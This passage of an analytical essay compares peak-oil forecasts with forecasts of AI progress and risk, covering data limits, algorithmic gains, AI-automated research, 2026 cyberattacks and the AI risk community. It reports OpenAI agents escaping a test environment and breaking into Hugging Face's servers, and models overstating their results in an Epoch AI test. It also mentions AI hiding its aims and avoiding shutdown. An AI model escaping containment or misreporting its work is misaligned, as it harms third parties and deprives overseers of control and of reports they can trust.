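Hubbert's American forecast worked in much the same way, and fast-growing demand again limits the effect of errors in the estimated stock. Ten times more text would delay the date it runs out by only 2.6 years. The estimate of the stock also grew, as estimates for old oil fields did. The paper's first version, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Researchers then found that training on carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than training on hand-picked sources, so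 a lot of text that had looked second-rate became usable.

But Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get round the data shortage by using data more efficiently, generating synthetic data, and training on other kinds of data, so they did not conclude that AI would stall. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 percent.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made the idea famous in December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS conference that data was "the fossil fuel of AI" and that "we have but one internet". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he argued that the field had reached "peak data". He said pretraining "as we know it" would end, but he too expected something to take over, and named agents and synthetic data.

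Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had gone further a month earlier in a post headed *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*.

### What developers used instead

A substitute was already on sale, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It trained them heavily with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the correct ones. The developer needs problems with checkable answers but doesn't need people to write out the solutions. Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before answering, so users can get better answers by paying for more computation when they use the model.

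Models can generate practically unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can become repetitive and unrealistic. Checking the output helps most in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can reject wrong answers. AI has also improved fastest in these areas, so generated text is a better substitute for human writing when training some skills than others.

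Even so, overall progress sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14. The top non-reasoning model of September 2024 scored about 133, so growth of 6 points a year would have brought the top score to about 143 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, about 19 points higher, which is nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecast of no progress after September 2024 would have been about 29 points too low.

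The date of the acceleration is less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed it in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, but their method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI instead tested which curves best predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

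Marcus could reply that he was criticising pretraining on ever more data, and that OpenAI had to add something else. Peakists similarly narrowed their claim to conventional oil. His point about methods would be fair, but it wouldn't make a forecast that AI would stall correct, and even the claim about pretraining now looks doubtful.

Developers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so other kinds of text may show a smaller change, and the faster trend covers less than a year. But such a fall is hard to reconcile with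 the idea that pretraining was nearly exhausted in 2024.

Developers may not even have used most of the text yet. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Villalobos and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens D that makes the best use of C calculations:

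D = √(20C / 6)

With C at 10^26, D is about 18 trillion tokens, less than 5 percent of the effective stock. Developers often use much more text than this formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the leading models may exceed the recommended ratio of text to model size by a factor of up to 100. At the same C, a factor of 100 would raise D tenfold, to nearly half the stock. Outsiders can't tell where in this range developers are.

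### Better algorithms

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly developers were learning to do more with the same computation. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation F in this way:

capability = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation, and b rises as algorithms improve. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

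If a shortage of text had stopped training runs from growing at all, better algorithms alone would still have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half the 0.55 that the leading models actually gained. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 calculations to train would have needed about 3 × 10^24.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's models. Depending on which family supplies k, the yearly improvement could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. Kaplan supports a high figure. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses for training. If Ho's data contained similar overestimates for the newest models, the paper credited computation with gains that came from algorithms.

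Patel and Han got a much lower figure from small experiments. They trained models using the methods and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 calculations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and some improvements help only at large scale.

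Patel and Han's experiments also show that "one internet" was misleading, because people kept finding better ways to collect and select text from it, and this accounted for most of the gain. They add that nobody can improve a fixed collection forever, and that they didn't test whether synthetic data can take over. A shortage of good data could still slow pretraining, but the sceptics were wrong to treat a limit on one input as a limit on AI.

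### Can AI research speed itself up?

*AI 2027* goes from automated AI research to superintelligence within months, which assumes that cheap, fast researchers can make up for everything else research needs. The objection is simple arithmetic. If AI makes a share f of the research process s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

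If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, research would go only five times faster, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. That 20 percent might consist of waiting for experiments to finish or for new chips to arrive.

The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* took some account of this. In it, fully automated coding sped up research only about fivefold. But the forecast assumed a speedup of roughly 25-fold for AI as good as the best human researchers and 250-fold for AI far better than them. By the formula, AI would have to speed up at least 96 percent of the process to reach 25-fold, and 99.6 percent to reach 250-fold. A brilliant researcher might need fewer experiments, which would shrink the slow part. The main dispute is over how far it could shrink, and nobody has observed research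 done by AI this capable.

The evidence from 2026 covers much smaller speed-ups. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 percent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

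After an 11-week investigation that included interviews with roughly 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace by 80 percent on the main estimate and by about a third on the 1.4 estimate.

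By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computation and organisational investment. Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The company's view or its work may have changed, but the two statements are hard to combine into one estimate.

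In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. This was only one task, but the result suggests that AI could greatly speed up coding and routine experiments before it could supply the research ideas.

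This evidence fits a real but modest speed-up, at least in some companies, but doesn't show where it will stop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that bottlenecks might still appear. Peakists saw no adequate substitutes for oil coming and were wrong, and failing to see a bottleneck in AI is similarly weak evidence that there isn't one.

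Chips are the most likely bottleneck, because experiments run on them. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual training runs have been smaller than outsiders thought. More chips need more electricity. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook, slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting data centre growth. Better AI might help engineers design power equipment, but workers still have to build and install it.

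In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers another possible limit on AI progress. Some algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so part of past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing computation. In that case, progress would slow if computation stopped growing. Davidson agrees that this counts against a self-sustaining acceleration, but thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress. He has to guess how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

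Slow adoption by customers matters less when a company is using AI to improve its own AI, but it would still delay the effects on everyone else. Only about a quarter of American businesses were using AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune. Forecasters who move straight from a laboratory breakthrough to a transformed economy leave out adoption, which has usually taken years.

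### AI harm has no price

Expensive oil made conservation and new supply profitable, so people relieved the shortage without having to agree that there was one. Nothing similar happens automatically when AI becomes dangerous. A more capable system earns its developer more money even if it also increases the risk to other people, and in that case companies have a financial incentive to increase the danger.

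Customers put some pressure on companies to make AI safer. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example, because Uber and Cruise both left the business after serious accidents while the more cautious Waymo expanded. But this pressure works best when the buyer suffers the harm or the public can easily see who caused it. Criminals who rent an AI system to attack hospitals will keep paying for it if the attacks succeed.

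Liability can make a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company has to lose. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and removes a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that would cost the public $50 billion. On average, it prevents $500 million of harm a year, five times its cost. But if the company has only $5 billion to lose, the safeguard saves its owners an average of $50 million a year, so they would do better to take the risk and let the company go bankrupt if the accident happens. Compulsory insurance could correct part of this problem, but no insurer can compensate anyone for human extinction.

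Regulators can act before an accident. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission restrict dangerous models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is just under $2 billion for a company earning $65 billion a year. Such a fine would make many precautions worth paying for but, like liability, it is weak when the possible harm is far larger. In those cases the power to keep a model off the market matters more, provided that regulators recognise the danger in time and the harm occurs only after release.

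Incidents can also prompt companies to change. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests after its models misbehaved on real websites. But people can only learn this way if they notice small accidents, and if those accidents resemble the large ones to come. An AI system that deliberately hid its aims would provide fewer warnings. People also had years to respond to expensive oil. They would have no chance to learn from an AI catastrophe that unfolded within weeks or that nobody could reverse.

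### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expected AI's effects to be large but similarly slow, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also wanted governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, because nobody can reliably stop AI from spreading.

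This is a better argument than "something will turn up", because it includes specific means of adaptation and a reason to expect enough time for them. The modest share of businesses using AI and the lack of large effects on economic growth and employment so far both support it.

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). One of his objections was that people don't wait for institutions to approve AI. Many doctors, for example, were already using chatbots at work. The more serious objection is that AI research itself could be an exception to slow adoption. Software companies took up coding agents within months, and a company can automate its own research without permission from hospitals or banks.

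Later that year, people from both sides published a joint statement agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI, if it came soon, would not be normal. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on a forecast of AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's findings on slow adoption are good evidence about present AI, but they can't establish how well people would adapt to a system working against them.

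### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking and defence against it, and said "The timeline is not years, it is months." This consequence forecast had a short deadline, and events soon tested it.

The defenders moved first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, while officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that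 AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses "faster than ever".

The AI-driven attacks came anyway, and on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software written for security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com. That is a rate of about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of those breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has an exact count.

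Three weeks before the NCSC reported the rise, British officials said that experts weren't yet seeing one. Even a well-funded agency that was looking for the change needed about two months to recognise it. That delay is tolerable for data theft but would be a serious problem with a faster or more destructive harm.

The other details support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI had made attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent. The agency warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

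But good security practice costs money, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A company that neglects its security often bears only part of the cost when its customers' data is lost in a breach, so it has too little reason to improve. Software makers can fix a weakness once for everybody, but thousands of organisations must then each install the fix.

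AI can also make existing defences less effective by speeding up attacks. Suppose an organisation installs patches every 30 days, and attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published patch into a working attack. On average, each patch leaves the organisation exposed for less than two days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the average rises to 14 days, even though the organisation patches as often as before.

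Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, predicted in September that attacks would grow because defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. They did grow, although he gave no number and the rise may already have begun when he made the prediction. The defensive response isn't complete, so it is too early to say which side will gain more in the long run.

Cybercrime also offers unusually good conditions for adaptation, because attacks are frequent, defenders can study them afterwards, most victims recover, and people pay a large industry to prevent them. If people fail to adapt to cybercrime, they are unlikely to do better against rarer and less visible dangers. But success would be much weaker evidence that they could prevent a catastrophe they had never seen.

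The test was already getting harder in December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models solved the most difficult hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although its designers hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Attackers that autumn had mostly relied on cheap models and old weaknesses. If attackers get cheap models that reliably find new weaknesses, patching known ones will protect people less.

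## AI risk forecasters as a community, 2022 to 2026

Peakists admired forecasters with one early success, mostly read people who agreed with them, and dismissed economists. AI risk forecasters share some of these habits, but they correct their forecasts more openly and have tried harder to find out why others disagree. They are also much closer to the industry they warn about, which employs many of them. All of this affects how much an outsider should trust their consensus, though it doesn't show whether their forecasts are right.

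### One early success

Deming writes that admirers "heralded" Hubbert "as a prophet" after American oil production peaked in 1970. The nearest equivalent in AI is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story about 2026 helped make *AI 2027* famous. His success is better evidence of forecasting skill than Hubbert's, because it covers dozens of separate claims. But his correct claims were mostly about technology and business. His record on how governments behave is poor, and he has no record on whether AI will turn against its makers, so his success gives little reason to trust him on either.

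Other forecasters don't simply follow him. titotal publicly criticized his team's model in detail, his colleague Eli Lifland publishes different dates, and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects slower progress. Deference to METR is more of a concern. Several forecasters changed their minds in November 2026 because of its estimate of Anthropic's progress, although they couldn't see most of the evidence.

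### Who joins

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score for five of the statements.

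| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

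The gaps are large, but the sample of safety researchers is tiny. All nine of their averages are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so worry may cause the knowledge. Another term in the test, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from Yudkowsky's writings, and knowing it mostly shows that someone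 has read them. Peakists could have given economists a similar test on Deffeyes's straight line, and it too would mostly have shown who had read peakist work.

Concern extends well beyond the safety community. Field cites a survey of thousands of authors at a leading AI conference, in which roughly 40 percent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. The peakists' forecast of collapse had far less support among energy economists.

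Some of this concern is mild. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

### Why opponents did not converge

In April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposed views on AI risk discuss them at length. If they disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, this should have brought them closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

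The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other's view. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as a test of the limits of such collaborations.

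One finding was unlikely to settle the matter. To move from a 0.12 percent probability of catastrophe (odds of about 1 to 832) to 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4), a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A worrying test result is much weaker evidence than that, because it could well occur even in a world where AI turns out fine.

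The institute found little evidence that the disagreement came from a lack of engagement between the groups or from different expectations for the next few years. The groups differed more in their deeper assumptions. The sceptics thought that change usually comes gradually and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares optimists' and pessimists' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast and traces the dispute more to causal models and forecasts than to moral values.

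This result should lower confidence in both groups' numbers, which depend heavily on assumptions that have barely been tested. But the groups were much closer about the long run. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, the sceptics said 30 percent and the concerned group said 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this surprising. Peakists and economists likewise agreed that oil would eventually peak but disagreed about when. The comparison is imperfect, because the thousand-year question also covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

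### Causes the forecast serves

Beliefs about AI risk correlate with wishes about AI. In Field's survey, people who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Some respondents may believe what suits their wishes, but someone who thinks people can't turn AI off has a good reason not to want it, so the correlation can't show which came first. Schneider-Mayerson's surveys of peakists had the same problem.

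Many AI risk forecasters started out wanting advanced AI to be built, which counts against wishful thinking as the main explanation for their forecasts. Yudkowsky originally set out to build it. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay posted on LessWrong in mid-2025, recalls that in 2011 the forum's community hoped for rapid scientific progress and a spacefaring humanity. Many peakists, by contrast, wanted industrial civilisation to end.

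The same essay criticizes the community for spending about two decades frightening people into donating money, recruiting others or doing research. It also suggests that some members project old emotional pain onto AI, though it acknowledges uncertainty about this, and the claim would be hard to test. Opponents have attachments too, since people who look forward to rapid technological progress have a reason to like the argument that forecasts of disaster always fail.

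### Outside experts

Some AI risk advocates treat sceptical experts much as peakists treated economists. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) puts AI researchers who doubt the risk under the heading "Wrong Experts", on the grounds that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in AI safety. He also calls many sceptics "deniers" and suggests that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

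He is right about expertise. Geoffrey Hinton knew a lot about AI and still gave bad advice about radiologists. But safety researchers have no scored record of forecasting catastrophe either, so the distinction doesn't make them the right experts. The comparison with evolution is worse, because it discredits sceptics without answering their arguments. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes a cruder way of doing this when it asks LessWrong users to stop calling outsiders "normies" and "NPCs" (background characters in video games).

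There is also good evidence that AI risk forecasters are open to their critics. The AI Futures Project helped titotal prepare a critique of its model, and people from both sides of the "normal technology" debate published a joint statement. The peakists did little that was comparable.

### Money and employers

Volunteers wrote most of the peak oil movement's material, but people can make a career of AI risk. Open Philanthropy has funded the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI, and it employed Ajeya Cotra when she wrote her timelines report. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A researcher who decided that the risk was negligible might have trouble getting another grant. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute prominently published the superforecasters' very low estimates of the risk, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to please a worried funder.

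The bigger difference from peak oil is that many people inside AI companies share the forecasters' concern. Some leading peak oil forecasters had worked for oil companies, but most oil companies and energy economists disputed that the world peak was near. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

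People inside AI labs see systems before anyone else does, so their warnings deserve attention. But they also have reasons to exaggerate, since investors may pay more for a company whose product seems powerful enough to be dangerous. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the companies "lousy messengers" on safety but says it would be foolish to ignore them. The companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They gave up little by signing, because the statement didn't commit any company to slowing down.

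Employees can also have reasons to keep quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

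Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

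OpenAI announced that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations, but it gave no details and didn't connect the violations to METR.

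Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons for confidentiality that it may be unable to discuss in public. But the three feared that their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, which could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules. OpenAI had already closed several safety teams. The Next Web lists the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power and dissolved in May 2024, and the Mission Alignment team, which lasted 16 months.

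Much of the best evidence about AI now comes from inside a few companies. If employees stop talking to outside evaluators, forecasters will have to rely more on what the companies choose to publish.

### When a date passes

Campbell kept predicting a peak after his dates had passed. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes a "stop loss order" to try to prevent a similar pattern, borrowing the term for an investor's instruction to sell automatically if a price falls too far. If January 2028 feels basically like mid-2025, the community would pause and reconsider its focus on doom. The writer expects people to say instead that artificial general intelligence will take a little longer but is still just around the corner. They might also claim that *AI 2027* prevented its own forecast from coming true by alarming so many people.

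One commenter objected that most forecasters with short timelines expected the crucial period to be about 2032 to 2037, and that most people didn't expect anything terrible by 2028. This objection was fair in 2025, but it has become less convincing since November 2026, when Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

People can work out in advance how much a missed date should change their minds. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two models of AI progress. The fast model gives a 60 percent chance of reaching some milestone by January 2028, and the slow one gives 10 percent. If the date passes without the milestone, the weight on the fast model should fall from 50 to about 31 percent. After a second miss with the same odds, it should fall to about 16 percent.

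The essay's test also treats AI progress and AI harm as one question. AI in December 2026 can already do far more than it could in mid-2025, so the situation is unlikely to feel the same in 2028, even if there has been no catastrophe. A better test would score capability forecasts separately, then check whether the harm that forecasters expected from those capabilities had begun.

AI forecasters are better than peakists were at publicly checking their own forecasts. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, and Cotra published a correction to her January 2026 forecast two months later. Catastrophe is harder to bet on, because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is equivalent to a thirteen-year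 loan at about 5.5 percent interest after inflation, so someone might accept it without expecting the world to end.

### Do doom forecasts always fail?

*Lessons From Peak Oil*, a July 2025 essay, argues that peak oil forecasts failed for reasons that also apply to other forecasts of disaster, including some about AI. Peak oil forecasters underestimated new technology and people's ability to adapt, treated resources as fixed, and extended trends without allowing for feedback. The essay suggests that AI risk forecasters sometimes underestimate adaptation too, by assuming that nobody can make AI safe and that governance won't improve.

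That is a fair criticism of some forecasters, but the other criticisms don't apply well to AI. New technology relieved the oil shortage, but it is the source of the danger from AI, so someone who underestimates it will expect too little risk. AI harm also doesn't depend on a fixed stock of anything. The essay warns against complacency and includes AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, among the legitimate risks. It doesn't claim that such forecasts always fail.

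*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, relies on a longer list of ways people expected civilisation to end before AI: ever more destructive war, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. It grants that each prediction needs its own evaluation, but argues that the pattern shows a demand for apocalypses that has little to do with the evidence.

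Eight failed prophecies do not rule out a substantial risk from the next. Laplace's standard rule for estimating a probability from a short record adds one success and one failure to the count. With no catastrophes in eight cases, it gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the next, which is higher than the tournament experts' median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. The estimate rises to 12.5 percent if the three nuclear fears count as one, and falls to 1 percent if the list includes ninety more failed prophecies. The rule is crude, and its result depends heavily on who draws up the list.

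Some entries also remain untested. No one has fought a large nuclear war, so we can't check forecasts of what one would do. And if a forecast of extinction had come true, no one would be left to compile a list like this, though survivors would remember lesser collapses.

If we count forecasts of catastrophe as correct only when civilisation ends, we miss the ones that were partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. He was wrong about that, but Palladium credits people like him with foreseeing the bombing of cities. AI risk forecasters could also be right that something terrible will happen, even if they are wrong about extinction.

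Averted disasters are harder to classify. Scientists warned that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and then found the damage. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and companies replaced them worldwide because of that agreement. Yet Palladium counts the damage among the problems that industry solved. Suppose three out of ten warnings are sound and people act on all three in time. The record will then contain no disasters, though three would have happened if people had ignored the warnings.

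Forecasters can excuse any failed prediction by claiming that their warning prevented the harm. Ozone scientists could support that claim by pointing to a measured cause and a specific remedy. Peak oil forecasters couldn't, because shale companies were responding to high prices and governments hadn't carried out any rescue plan. AI risk forecasters who want to make this claim in 2028 should say now which actions would prevent the harm and how anyone could tell whether those actions had worked.

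Other comparisons support different conclusions. Most recent forecasts of AI capabilities predicted slower progress than actually occurred. When people have met others with much more powerful technology, the weaker side has often done badly. Peak oil closely resembles forecasts that AI will run out of data or electricity, but it is much less relevant to whether people can control a system more capable than themselves.

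AI risk forecasters can say that this time is different, but peak oil forecasters said so too. *The great energy descent*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people also discuss AI risk, argued that the situation differed from past oil shocks because production was now declining in most countries. It forecast that world production would decline before 2040 and said it might never return to its November 2018 level. The total supply of liquid fuels has since passed its 2018 level, as can happen when growth in a few countries outweighs decline in most.

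Forecasters who argue that AI differs from oil have to show how the difference affects the outcome. They can do this fairly well for capabilities, which have repeatedly arrived earlier than forecast. For catastrophe, they need evidence that training produces harmful goals that developers can't detect or correct. Neither a list of failed prophecies nor the differences between AI and oil can settle whether it does.
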